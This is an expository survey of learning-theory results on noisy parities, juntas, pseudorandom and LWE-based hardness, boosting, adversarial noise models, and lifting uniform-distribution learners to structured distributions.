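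No polynomial-time algorithm has appeared since. In August 2026, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* still assumed that none exists for uniform inputs and constant noise.

Noise with a known structure is easier to handle. According to *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026), Arora and Ge found polynomial-time algorithms for errors that satisfy a known polynomial equation. Suppose examples come in groups of three, and at least one label in each group is correct. The product of the three errors is then always 0. Each error is the label plus a sum of the unknowns s_i, so every group gives a cubic equation in the s_i. If the learner treats each product of up to three unknowns as a new unknown, the equations become linear and Gaussian elimination works again. With 100 bits, there are 166,750 such products. Independent noise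 satisfies no such equation, since any pattern of errors can occur.

### Why averages cannot find a parity

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model to study which algorithms can tolerate random noise. A statistical query learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ to within τ. It never sees individual examples. The low-degree algorithm fits this model, and Servedio notes that most standard PAC algorithms have a version that fits it too.

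With labels of 1 and −1, we can write any query as

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y b(x),

where a(x) is the average of φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Random noise doesn't affect the average of a(x), and it multiplies the average of y b(x) by 1 − 2η. A learner that knows η can therefore undo the noise by dividing, which is why every efficient statistical query learner also gives an efficient learner for noisy labels.

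Kearns proved that parities have no efficient learner of this kind, even under the uniform distribution. If the target is χ_S, the average of the query is

E[a(x)] + E[b(x)χ_S(x)] = E[a(x)] + b̂(S).

The first part does not depend on S. By Parseval's theorem, at most 1/τ² of the coefficients b̂(S) are larger than τ in absolute value. For every other parity, E[a(x)] is a valid answer to the query. Suppose the learner always receives this answer. Each query then rules out at most 1/τ² parities, and after q queries at least 2^n − q/τ² remain possible. But a hypothesis with error at most 1/4 on a parity has a correlation of at least 1/2 with it, and by Parseval again, this can hold for at most four parities. The learner therefore needs

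q ≥ τ²(2^n − 4)

queries. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a million, that is more than 10^18. A randomised learner has the same difficulty when the target is a random parity.

This lower bound requires no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that use averages. Gaussian elimination and the algorithm of Blum and colleagues avoid it by combining individual examples. The bound also relies on the parities being orthogonal, which they are not when the bits are biased.

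The same argument applies to parities of exactly k bits, with the number of such parities in place of 2^n. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 such parities. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves can compute a parity of ten bits, so no learner that uses only averages can learn polynomial-size decision trees or DNF formulas in polynomial time under the uniform distribution. For such learners, the low-degree algorithm's n^O(log s) running time on decision trees is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent.

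### Juntas

A junta learner must find the k bits, out of n, that determine the label. It can test every set of k bits and keep one where examples that match on those bits always have the same label. *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* (2025) proves that two different k-juntas disagree on at least a 2^(−k) share of inputs, so the learner needs few examples under the uniform distribution. For 100 bits and k = 3, about 165 examples are enough to rule out every 3-junta except the target with 95% confidence. But the search takes time of order n^k.

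Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio reduced the time to about n^(0.7k) in 2004. Their learner estimates the Fourier coefficients of all sets of up to d bits, which takes about n^d steps. If a nonempty set has a nonzero coefficient, its bits are relevant, and the learner can fix them and continue with the rest. If all these coefficients are zero, then by a theorem from cryptography the target is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most k − d. In the extreme case, a parity of k bits, every coefficient below degree k is zero and the polynomial has degree 1. The learner can find the polynomial by solving a linear system with one unknown for each product of up to k − d bits. With fast matrix multiplication, this takes about N^2.4 steps for N unknowns. Estimating the coefficients and solving the system take equal time when d is about 0.7k.

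In 2012, Gregory Valiant found a faster way to do the first step. His algorithm looks for correlated pairs among partial parities of about d/2 bits each, instead of testing each set of d bits separately, and uses matrix multiplication to avoid comparing all pairs. This lowers the total to about n^(0.6k). For 1,000 bits and k = 10, ignoring constants, n^k is 10^30, the earlier improvement lowers it to 10^21, and Valiant's lowers it to 10^18. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) still lists Valiant's bound as the record and calls the search for a much faster algorithm a major open problem.

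Monotone and symmetric juntas are easier to learn than general ones. *Multiple Random Oracles Are Better Than One* (2008) reports that monotone k-juntas take time polynomial in n and 2^k under the uniform distribution, since every relevant bit of a monotone function correlates with the label. Symmetric juntas, whose labels depend only on the number of 1s among the relevant bits, take time n^O(k/log k). Any junta on log₂ n bits has a DNF formula with at most n terms, so a polynomial-time learner for DNF formulas from uniform random examples would also have to learn these juntas.

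### Classes that contain pseudorandom functions

Pseudorandom functions make polynomial-size circuits hard to learn from uniform inputs, even with membership queries. Michael Kharitonov extended this hardness to constant-depth circuits in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-Specific Learning* (1993). The low-degree algorithm learns these circuits in quasi-polynomial time. Kharitonov assumed that factoring m-bit products of two primes, each congruent to 3 mod 4, takes time 2^(m^γ) for some constant γ > 0.

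The idea is to make the pseudorandom function small and add irrelevant bits. A circuit with ℓ layers can compute a suitable pseudorandom function on m bits with about 2^(m^(c/ℓ)) gates, for some constant c. If m = (log₂ n)^(ℓ/c), this is only n gates, so the circuit has polynomial size on inputs of n bits. But a learner would need time of about

2^((log₂ n)^(γℓ/c)),

which is more than any polynomial once ℓ is larger than c/γ. The exponent in this lower bound is a power of log n that grows with the number of layers, as it is in the running time of Linial and colleagues. Under Kharitonov's assumption, no algorithm can therefore replace their quasi-polynomial time with polynomial time for all constant depths.

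Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi (2021) obtained a similar result for just three layers in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*. A local pseudorandom generator turns n secret random bits into a much longer string, and each output bit depends on only k of the secret bits. A much-studied rule uses five of them:

s_a + s_b + s_c + s_d s_e (modulo 2).

The positions a to e are public and random for each output bit. This becomes a learning problem if the input is a list of positions and the label is the corresponding output bit. With 1,024 secret bits, a position takes ten bits to write, so a uniformly random string of 50 bits encodes a random list of five positions. For any fixed secret, a three-layer circuit can compute the label. If a learner predicted these labels clearly better than guessing, we could use it to distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

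There are only about n^k possible lists, so a learner with enough examples could memorise the label of every list. Daniely and Vardi therefore assume that for every exponent s, there are a constant k and a rule whose output still looks random at length n^s. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than guessing on all three-layer circuits of polynomial size under the uniform distribution.

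### Halfspaces with arbitrary labels

L1 polynomial regression agnostically learns halfspaces under the Gaussian distribution in time n^O(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) gives evidence that no algorithm can do much better.

Their assumption concerns learning with errors (LWE), a problem similar to noisy parity but with whole numbers modulo q instead of bits. The task is to distinguish noisy linear equations that share a secret solution from equations with random right-hand sides. They assume that no algorithm can do this in time 2^(n^(1−c)), for any constant c > 0.

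They first use LWE to show that certain striped labellings are hard to distinguish from coin tosses. Each labelling divides the space into slabs of width w, perpendicular to a secret direction, and the labels alternate between 1 and −1 from slab to slab. A halfspace whose boundary lies between two central slabs does slightly better than guessing, because the gains and losses from slabs further out nearly cancel and leave part of the gain from the central two. With w = 0.1, the halfspace is right on about 52% of inputs, so an agnostic learner with ε somewhat below 0.02 must also beat guessing. No learner can do that when the labels are coin tosses, so this learner would distinguish the two cases. Narrower slabs correspond to smaller ε and a harder LWE problem.

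The theorem covers ε up to 1/(log n)^(1/2+c), for any constant c > 0. For every α < 2, a learner needs time at least

n^Ω(1/(ε√log n)^α),

or 2^(n^0.99) if that is smaller. If ε = 1/log n, the exponent of n is almost log n in the lower bound and about (log n)² in the upper bound. The two are much closer when ε is a small negative power of n, since the √log n then matters little and the lower bound has almost 1/ε² in its exponent. For a constant ε the theorem gives no bound, but regression then takes polynomial time. The result also depends on demanding an error of OPT + ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that polynomial-time algorithms achieve C × OPT + ε for some constant C.

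Before this, the best lower bound for general algorithms was n^Ω(log(1/ε)), which Klivans and Kothari derived from the assumed hardness of learning noisy parities on few bits. Researchers had already proved a lower bound for statistical query learners that nearly matches the running time of regression, but an algorithm that uses individual examples might have beaten it, just as Gaussian elimination beats the statistical query bound for parities.

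Two advances in 2026 have not refuted the LWE assumption. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves LWE for certain parameters in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). This is faster than 2^(cn) but, for large n, slower than 2^(n^0.99), so it does not contradict the assumption. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that in November an AI model at Anthropic found a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. These versions of LWE have extra algebraic structure, which the halfspace result does not use. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers found no new attack by conventional computers and no quantum improvement for less structured lattices.

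### Distribution, noise or class

Membership queries make these problems easier, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from having only random examples. A parity with 10% of its labels flipped has a Fourier coefficient of about 0.8, so a search for large coefficients finds it in polynomial time when queries are allowed. For juntas, a learner can take two inputs with different labels and change one of them in half of the bits where they differ. The new input's label differs from that of one of the original two, so the learner repeats the step with that pair and isolates one relevant bit out of 1,000 within ten steps. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) uses queries to learn halfspaces agnostically on uniform bits in time poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε), where the exponent of n no longer depends on ε. With random examples alone, the method only matches the earlier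 running time, apart from a term that depends on ε.

Noise makes parities and halfspaces hard to learn; with correct labels, both are easy under every distribution. Juntas are hard even without noise because, under the uniform distribution, the relevant bits may be uncorrelated with the label, both individually and in small groups. The uniform distribution is part of the difficulty, since a moderate random bias in the bits usually makes learning easier. Pseudorandom functions are hard because of the class itself, which is not learnable even with correct labels and membership queries.

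## What does a distribution-free guarantee give that a distribution-specific one does not?

A distribution-free guarantee still holds after someone changes the distribution of the inputs. Another algorithm can therefore construct new distributions and run the learner on examples from them. Boosting works this way to turn a learner that barely beats guessing into an accurate one. The guarantee also limits the damage from an adversary who deletes examples, and it lets people use a learner without knowing how their inputs are distributed.

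### Boosting

A weak learner only has to do slightly better than random guessing. For every distribution D and every target in the class, its hypothesis must with high probability have error at most 1/2 − γ, where γ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over a polynomial in n. Kearns and Valiant asked whether every class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient PAC learner. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), Schapire proved that it does.

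Running the weak learner many times on D and taking a majority vote is not enough, because it may return the same hypothesis every time. Schapire's method changes the distribution between runs:

1. Run the weak learner on examples from D. Call its hypothesis h₁.
2. Toss a fair coin for each new example. On heads, draw from D until h₁ labels an example correctly, and on tails until h₁ labels one wrongly. Run the weak learner on the examples kept this way to get h₂.
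3. Draw from D again, but keep only examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree. Run the weak learner on these to get h₃.
4. Label new inputs by a majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃.

Under the distribution in step 2, h₁ is right exactly half the time. The weak learner has to beat guessing there too, so it cannot return h₁ again.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and each hypothesis has error 0.4 under the distribution it was trained on.

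| Round | Distribution | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 inputs, equally likely | h₁ is wrong on 400 |
| 2 | Half the probability on those 400 inputs, half on the other 600 | h₂ is wrong on 160 of the 400 and 240 of the 600 |
| 3 | The 480 inputs on which h₁ and h₂ disagree, equally likely | h₃ is wrong on 192 |

The vote is wrong on the 160 inputs where h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, and on the 192 where h₃ casts a wrong deciding vote. That makes 352 mistakes, an error of 0.352. If h₂'s mistakes were divided differently between the two groups, the total would still be 352. In general, three hypotheses, each with error at most a, give a vote with error at most 3a² − 2a³.

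Schapire then applies the procedure recursively, using the whole procedure as a better learner in each of the three rounds. Starting from 0.4, the error bound falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002. These six levels need at most 3^6 = 729 weak hypotheses.

A guarantee for D alone covers only the first round. The distributions in the next two rounds depend on h₁ and h₂, and through them on the unknown target, so nobody can specify them in advance. The recursion creates many more such distributions. The weak learner must therefore succeed under every distribution.

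Schapire's theorem also strengthens hardness results. If no efficient learner can guarantee 99.9% accuracy under every distribution, then none can guarantee even 51%. The theorem has a consequence for circuits too. The size of a boosted hypothesis grows only polynomially in log(1/ε), so a polynomial-size hypothesis can reach an error below 2^(−n), which under the uniform distribution means it is correct on every input. If small circuits could beat guessing on a function under every distribution, boosting would therefore combine them into a polynomial-size circuit that computes the function exactly. So for any function that no polynomial-size circuit computes, there is some distribution under which no small circuit approximates it even roughly.

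### Monotone functions under the uniform distribution

Weak learning does not imply strong learning when the distribution is fixed. The standard example is the class of all monotone functions, for which changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the label. Under the uniform distribution, three hypotheses are enough for weak learning, as Blum, Burch and Langford showed in *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions* (1998). These are the always-0 function, the always-1 function and the majority vote of all n bits. For every monotone target, at least one of them has error at most

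1/2 − 0.04/√n,

which is 49.6% for 100 bits. The learner only needs to estimate how often the label is 1. If the labels are nearly balanced it outputs the majority vote, and otherwise the more common label.

The majority vote has an advantage because a monotone function is 1 more often on inputs with more ones. The Kruskal–Katona theorem from combinatorics gives a minimum rate for this increase. For instance, if a monotone function on 100 bits is 1 on 45% of the inputs with 47 ones, it must be 1 on at least 49% of those with 53 ones.

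O'Donnell and Wimmer (2013), in *KKL, Kruskal--Katona, and Monotone Nets*, added the n single bits to the list of hypotheses and raised the advantage over guessing to order (log n)/√n. For Gaussian inputs, *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019) uses a similar approach to learn convex sets that are symmetric about the origin in polynomial time, with an advantage of order 1/√n.

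No efficient learner can do much better on monotone functions. Blum and colleagues proved that after s membership queries, the expected error on some monotone targets is still at least

1/2 − O(log(sn)/√n),

even with unlimited computing time. Their target is a random DNF formula without negations. They set t = log₂(3sn) and include each AND of t bits independently, with a probability that makes an input with n/2 ones positive half the time. To simplify the proof, they also let the learner see one true term for each positive answer. After s queries it knows at most s terms. A random test input satisfies any given term with probability 2^(−t), so it satisfies one of the known terms with probability at most 1/(3n). Negative answers rule out other terms, but too few to matter. For almost every test input, the learner therefore has little to go on except the number of 1s. With a hundred million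 bits and a trillion queries, the constants in the proof limit the accuracy to about 53%.

Boosting must therefore fail at some point. Suppose h₁ is the majority vote of 100 bits and the target is x₁, so h₁ has an error of about 46%. Step 2 then makes each input that h₁ gets wrong about 9% more likely, and every other input about 7% less likely. The new distribution is still close to uniform, but the majority vote does no better than random guessing on it, and the theorem about uniform inputs no longer applies.

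Under some distributions, even weak learning of monotone functions is impossible. One example is the uniform distribution over n-bit inputs with exactly n/2 ones. Turning one of these inputs into another always changes at least one bit from 1 to 0, so a monotone function can label them in any way. With 100 bits there are about 10^29 such inputs, and an adversary can choose their labels by coin tosses.

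Slower algorithms reach high accuracy under the uniform distribution. Bshouty and Tamon gave one that takes time n^O(√n/ε), according to *Learning circuits with few negations* (2014). They also proved that, for any c < 1, no algorithm running in time 2^(cn) can reach an error of 1/(√n log n).

The formulas in Blum and colleagues' proof have more terms than the learner has queries, so the proof leaves open whether monotone DNF formulas are learnable in time polynomial in their number of terms. *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (2026) proves that statistical query learners cannot learn them in that time, because they need more than polynomially many queries. Learners that use individual examples might still be able to.

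### Boosting that changes only the labels

A different kind of boosting works under a fixed distribution. Kanade and Kalai (2009), in *Potential-Based Agnostic Boosting*, and Feldman (2009), in *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting*, independently found methods that change only the inputs' labels.

In Feldman's version, labels are 1 and −1, and the booster maintains a prediction h(x) between −1 and 1, which starts at 0 everywhere. In each round it draws examples from D and replaces each label f(x) with a random one whose average is

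(f(x) − h(x))/2.

Suppose f(x) = 1. If h(x) is also 1, the new label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so no prediction beats guessing on this input. If h(x) is 0, the new label is 1 with probability 75%, and if h(x) is −1, it is always 1. The weak learner returns a hypothesis g that beats guessing by γ on these labels. The booster adds γg to h and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Each step lowers the average of (f(x) − h(x))² by at least 3γ². The average starts at no more than 1, so for γ = 0.1 there can be at most 33 steps. Feldman also adds a correction that uses the opposite of h's sign whenever that beats guessing on the new labels. Without it, the final error could be about twice the best possible.

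The weak learner must now be agnostic, because no concept fits the labels. Whenever some concept in the class beats guessing by α, the learner must beat guessing by γ. Boosting then gives an error of at most OPT + α + ε under the same D. The three-hypothesis learner for monotone functions does not meet this agnostic condition, because its analysis requires a monotone target. Feldman's theorem and the lower bound above together imply that no efficient learner can meet the condition for monotone functions under the uniform distribution.

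Parities do have such a learner if it can make membership queries, since the search for large Fourier coefficients finds any parity that agrees noticeably with the labels. This is enough to learn DNF formulas. A DNF formula f is the sign of a sum of W parities, where W is polynomial in n and the number of terms. Wherever f − h is not zero, it has the same sign as f, and the sum is at least 1 in absolute value. The average of the product of f − h and the sum is therefore at least the average of |f − h|. At least one of the W parities must account for 1/W or more of the product's average, so the weak learner can find a useful parity until h is close to f. Feldman uses this argument to prove Jackson's theorem more simply. Jackson had used ordinary boosting, so he first had to extend the weak learner to distributions close to uniform.

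The number of examples that agnostic boosting requires was not well understood until 2025. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) gives the first method that uses close to the minimum number of examples and runs in polynomial time when the other parameters are fixed.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Distribution-free learners also cope better with an adversary who can choose which examples to corrupt. Under malicious noise at rate η, the adversary gains control of each example independently with probability η and may replace it with any input and label. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and picks which examples to replace. The number of replacements has the same distribution in both models.

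Suppose the sample has 10,000 examples, 400 of which carry crucial information, and η is 5%. A malicious adversary can replace about 20 of those 400, while a nasty adversary can replace all of them.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that this extra power makes little difference to efficient distribution-free learning. If a polynomial-time algorithm learns a class to error ε under every distribution with malicious noise at rate η, then another polynomial-time algorithm learns it with nasty noise at the same rate to error

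1.01(ε(1 − η) + η).

For η = 5% and ε = 6%, this is about 10.8%.

The central step of the proof treats nasty noise as two operations, removing a share η of the clean examples and adding the same number of corrupted ones. The learner already tolerates malicious noise, so it can handle the added examples. Removing examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution from D to some D′, and a distribution-free learner still produces a hypothesis with error at most ε under D′. The removed part has probability at most η under D, so even if the hypothesis is wrong on all of it, the error under D is at most ε(1 − η) + η. The rest of the proof accounts for the nasty adversary seeing the whole sample before acting.

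Under the uniform distribution, nasty noise can be much harder to tolerate than malicious noise. If one-way functions exist, then for every number r there are a class and a constant rate η such that a polynomial-time algorithm learns the class to high accuracy with malicious noise at rate η, but no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/r.

In the construction, the labels on one part of the inputs encode a secret codeword, with each bit repeated on many inputs. The labels on the other part come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword. The codewords contain few 1s, so a nasty adversary can change every 1 in the sample's codeword part to a 0. That part then looks the same for every target, so the learner cannot predict the pseudorandom labels on the other part.

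A malicious adversary cannot remove all the 1s. It can add contradictory examples, but the learner then gets both labels for the same bit and treats that bit as missing. The code lets the learner narrow the possibilities to a short list even when many bits are missing, and the learner can test each candidate on the pseudorandom part.

This does not contradict the distribution-free theorem, because the class has no efficient distribution-free learner. Even without noise, any efficient learner would fail on a distribution that leaves out the codeword part.

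The gap is much smaller for algorithms whose output does not change when we add two copies of the same input, with opposite labels, to the sample. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η under a fixed distribution, an efficient learner for the same distribution tolerates nasty noise at any rate below about η/2. The factor of 2 arises because a malicious adversary needs one corrupted example to cancel a clean one and another to take its place. The low-degree algorithm has this property because the opposite labels cancel in every sum it computes. Blanc and colleagues call their counterexample artificial and ask whether any natural class shows a larger gap.

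All these differences concern computing time. With unlimited time, a learner that picks the concept that disagrees with the fewest examples reaches an error of order η in both models. The error cannot be much lower. Diochnos presents a theorem of Kearns and Li that no learner can guarantee error ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. If two concepts disagree on only one input, which has probability ε, the adversary can show that input with the wrong label as often as it appears with the right one, so the data look the same for both concepts. To guarantee an error of 10%, the noise rate must be below about 9.1%.

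A learner can halve this loss by answering at random on the disputed input. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) establishes the best possible errors for such randomised hypotheses under nasty noise. At noise rate η, a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee an error of only 2η. Randomisation lowers the optimum to 1.5η for distribution-free learners and to η for a fixed, known distribution. At a noise rate of 5%, these errors are 10%, 7.5% and 5%. The fixed-distribution learner can use a clean sample of unlabelled inputs instead of a full description of D. Blanc's distribution-free learner is efficient whenever empirical risk minimisation is, but the paper leaves open whether the same is possible for the fixed-distribution learner.

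### Learners that meet the standard

Several useful classes have polynomial-time learners that succeed under every distribution, provided the labels are correct. The elimination algorithm learns conjunctions, linear programming learns halfspaces, and Gaussian elimination learns parities. DNF formulas with a constant number of terms are also learnable if the learner may output a CNF formula.

Decision lists are another example. A decision list is an ordered list of rules that each test one literal, such as "if x₃ = 1, output 0; otherwise, if x₁ = 0, output 1; otherwise, output 0". Ronald Rivest showed in 1987 how to learn them. The learner finds a literal that is true on at least one remaining example, where all the remaining examples that make it true have the same label. It makes this literal and label the next rule, deletes the examples the rule covers, and repeats until all the remaining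 examples have the same label, which becomes the final output.

While examples remain, the learner can always add a rule, because the first rule in the target list that applies to at least one of them will work. No earlier rule applies to any of these examples, so every one that makes this rule's literal true has the rule's label. For 100 bits, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a count of all possible lists shows that about 5,100 examples are enough under any distribution.

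People who use distribution-free algorithms do not need to know whether their input bits are independent or balanced. For example, adding 100 copies of x₁ to the majority vote of 101 bits made the low-degree algorithm fail. The target is still a halfspace, so linear programming can reach any desired accuracy, with the same sample bound as for 201 independent bits.

When learning halfspaces, users only have to assume that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. They do not have to assume that the true labelling rule is a halfspace, because by uniform convergence any halfspace that fits a large enough sample has low error, wherever the labels came from. Users can check whether the program found a halfspace that fits the sample.

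People can also test the output of a distribution-specific learner on fresh examples, and the test is valid under every distribution. But if the hypothesis fails the test and the inputs do not follow the assumed distribution, the guarantee gives no reason to expect that more data or another run would help.

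## Is there a workable middle ground between one distribution and all of them?

A guarantee for a family of distributions could avoid this problem if the family included the distributions of real data but excluded those an adversary would build. There is no general theory of which families are learnable, so researchers have studied particular ones. Some extend algorithms for independent bits to inputs that split into a few simple pieces, or whose bits interact only weakly. Others allow every distribution that an efficient process could produce.

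### Cutting a distribution into simple pieces

A distribution with correlated bits may become simple once a few of the bits are known. Suppose that inputs have 100 bits, and that a decision tree of depth two sorts them into four leaves:

| Leaf | Probability under D | Probability under the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
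| x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Within each leaf, the 98 bits that the tree has not tested are fair and independent. Over the whole distribution, x₁ and x₂ agree on 65% of inputs, so D is not a product distribution. But a learner given the tree could sort its examples by leaf, run a uniform-distribution algorithm on each group, and use the tree to choose which group's hypothesis to apply to a new input.

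The depth d of the shallowest such tree measures how complex a distribution is. The uniform distribution has depth 0, and every distribution on n bits has depth at most n. *Lifting uniform learners via distributional decomposition* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn any uniform-distribution learner into one for distributions of small depth. The method first finds the tree and then learns on its leaves.

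To find the tree, the method estimates each bit's influence on D. The influence of bit i is the average change in 2^n D(x) when x is uniformly random and a fresh fair bit replaces bit i. In the example, x₁ and x₂ each have influence 0.3, x₃ has influence 0.1, and the other bits have none, so the total is 0.7. Testing x₁ leaves two halves whose total influence averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and testing x₂ and x₃ then brings that average to 0. A piece with total influence near 0 is close to uniform, so the method can stop there.

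Always testing the most influential bit can give a tree that is too deep. Here x₁ and x₂ tie, and a tree that tests x₂ first needs three levels. The method therefore tries the O(d) most influential bits at each node and searches for the best tree of depth d. If the original learner needs m examples, the new one runs in time poly(n) × (dm/ε)^O(d).

The drawback is that ordinary random examples are not enough to estimate influences in general. The method therefore uses subcube conditioning, which fixes the values of some bits and draws inputs from D with those values. It may fix almost all the bits, and so obtain inputs that D almost never produces. Someone collecting emails, for example, usually can't request an email with prescribed values for 95 of 100 words. Random examples do suffice for monotone distributions, in which changing a 0 to a 1 never makes an input less likely.

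### Choosing the tree by its predictions

Two years later, in *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, Blanc and colleagues removed the need for conditional samples. They start with a base learner that succeeds under every distribution in some base family, such as all product distributions. The family must be closed under fixing bits, so that conditioning on the values of some bits gives another member. If D has a depth-d tree whose leaves all belong to the family, the following algorithm learns under D from labelled random examples alone:

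1. Draw a training set and a separate test set from D.
2. For every choice of d bits and every setting of their values, run the base learner on the training examples with those values, and save its hypothesis.
3. Among all trees of depth d, find the one whose saved leaf hypotheses make the fewest mistakes on the test set.
4. Output this tree together with its leaf hypotheses.

With 100 bits and d = 2, there are 4,950 pairs of bits with four settings each, so step 2 produces 19,800 hypotheses. These can be combined into 980,100 trees, but step 3 does not have to try them all. A tree's total mistakes are the sum of the mistakes on the two sides of its root, so for each possible root the algorithm can pick the best second test on each side separately. The same method works for deeper trees. At d = 5 there are more than 10^61 trees but only about 2.4 billion hypotheses, and in general the running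 time is n^O(d).

The number of examples grows more slowly, as 2^O(d) × poly(n). A leaf with probability below ε/2^d can be ignored, because even 2^d such leaves have total probability below ε. If the base learner needs m examples, a training set of order 2^d m/ε examples gives every other leaf enough. The test set needs order 2^d log n/ε² examples. For the tree above and an expected error of at most 0.1, the constants in the proof give about 11,600 test examples, and 320 times as many training examples as the base learner needs to reach an error of 0.025.

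The true tree is one of the candidates, and the base learner's guarantee applies on each of its leaves, so its combined hypothesis has low error. Other trees may split D into pieces outside the base family, where the base learner could memorise the training labels, so choosing a tree by its training error would be unsafe. Because the test examples are independent of the saved hypotheses and there are only finitely many trees, a large enough test set estimates all their errors accurately at once. A tree with the lowest test error therefore has low error even if its pieces fall outside the base family, so the algorithm does not need to check whether it has found the true tree.

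No method could reliably find the tree from a reasonable number of random examples. Suppose a random half of all 100-bit strings are equally likely and the other half never occur. In a trillion examples from this distribution, the chance of any repeated string is below one in a million, and without repeats the data look like uniform data. For n-bit strings, telling the two distributions apart takes about 2^(n/2) examples. But the uniform distribution needs only a tree of depth 0, while the random half almost certainly needs depth n − O(log n), even to approximate it roughly, because every leaf of a shallower tree contains many strings that can occur and many that can't.

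A learner that predicts labels does not have to tell these cases apart. Its data look uniform, so its hypothesis is about as good as one learned from uniform data. Each string is at most twice as likely as under the uniform distribution, so on average over the random halves, the error at most roughly doubles.

The depth of the tree can depend heavily on the choice of base family. The low-degree algorithm failed on the majority vote of 101 fair bits when 100 copies of x₁ were added to the input. To split that input distribution into uniform pieces, a tree has to test x₁ and all its copies, which takes depth 101. If the pieces can be any product distributions, depth 1 is enough, because once x₁ is known, its copies are constants and the other bits are independent. The 2023 method could not use product distributions as pieces, because a biased bit has influence on D even if no tree needs to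 test it.

The newer algorithm also preserves noise tolerance. If the base learner's error is at most cη + ε when an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the labelled distribution, the error of the learner built from it is at most (2c + 2)η + O(ε). An extension replaces the tree with any partition of the inputs into subcubes, each defined by fixing at most d bits. Some distributions need a tree of depth almost n but only O(log n) fixed bits per subcube.

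### How deep are real distributions?

Blanc and colleagues do not estimate d for any real data, and d would have to be very small for the algorithm to be practical. With 1,000 bits, the algorithm runs the base learner about 1.3 billion times for d = 3 and 260 trillion times for d = 5. Lifting is most plausible when a few recorded attributes account for most of the correlations. For instance, an "is a child" bit might explain much of the correlation between height and weight.

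Many ordinary correlations do not have this form. Consider a chain of 100 bits, where the first is fair and each later bit equals the one before it with probability 0.9. Two neighbouring bits stay correlated unless the tree tests at least one of them, so an exact tree needs depth 50 even with product distributions at its leaves. Similarly, if an email's unrecorded topic makes 50 words more likely, a tree must test 49 of them to remove their correlation exactly, although testing a few informative words may remove most of it. The 2023 paper describes an older approach to hidden causes, by Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer, which treats D as a mixture of product distributions. Learning a mixture of k of them takes time n^O(k³).

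### Correlations that fade with distance

The chain is a simple example of a graphical model. Such a model has a graph with one node for each bit, and bits interact directly only if an edge joins them. In the Ising model, which comes from physics, bits take the values 1 and −1, and the probability of an input is proportional to

exp(Σ J_ij x_i x_j + Σ h_i x_i).

The first sum runs over the edges. A positive J_ij makes neighbours i and j tend to agree, and the external field h_i pushes bit i towards one value. If every J_ij is 0, this is a product distribution.

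Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning AC0 Under Graphical Models*, extended the theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan on constant-depth circuits to a large class of these models. They require two main conditions:

- **Strong spatial mixing.** Changing the values of some fixed bits has a negligible effect on the distribution of bits far away. In the chain, for example, the correlation between two bits r steps apart is 0.8^r, which is about 0.01 at 20 steps.
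- **Polynomial growth.** The number of nodes within r steps of any node grows at most polynomially in r. Within 20 steps there are 41 nodes on a long chain and 841 on a square grid, but over three million on a tree where each node has three neighbours.

A further condition keeps the bits' probabilities away from 0 and 1. Under these conditions, a learner can reach error ε on polynomial-size circuits with ℓ layers using

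n^((log(n/ε))^O(ℓ))

random examples, and in time polynomial in that number. The constant in the exponent depends on the model. This is quasi-polynomial, as it is for uniform inputs, and the constants are no more practical than in the uniform case.

The original proof relied on the Fourier basis, and no one knows a usable basis of this kind for most graphical models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead transfer the result for the uniform distribution using two maps. A sampler turns a string u of independent random bits into an input x with distribution D, and an inverse sampler takes x and returns a random u that could have produced it.

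Both maps are simple for the chain. For each bit after the first, the sampler either copies the previous bit, with probability 0.8, or uses a fresh fair bit, with probability 0.2. Neighbours then agree with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, as required. The string u records these choices and the fresh bits. Each x_i equals the most recent fresh bit, and the probability that this bit lies outside the last 60 positions for any of the 100 bits is below 0.0002. A circuit can therefore compute x_i with one layer of ANDs and one OR. Each AND checks whether one of these 60 positions holds the most recent fresh bit and whether that bit is 1.

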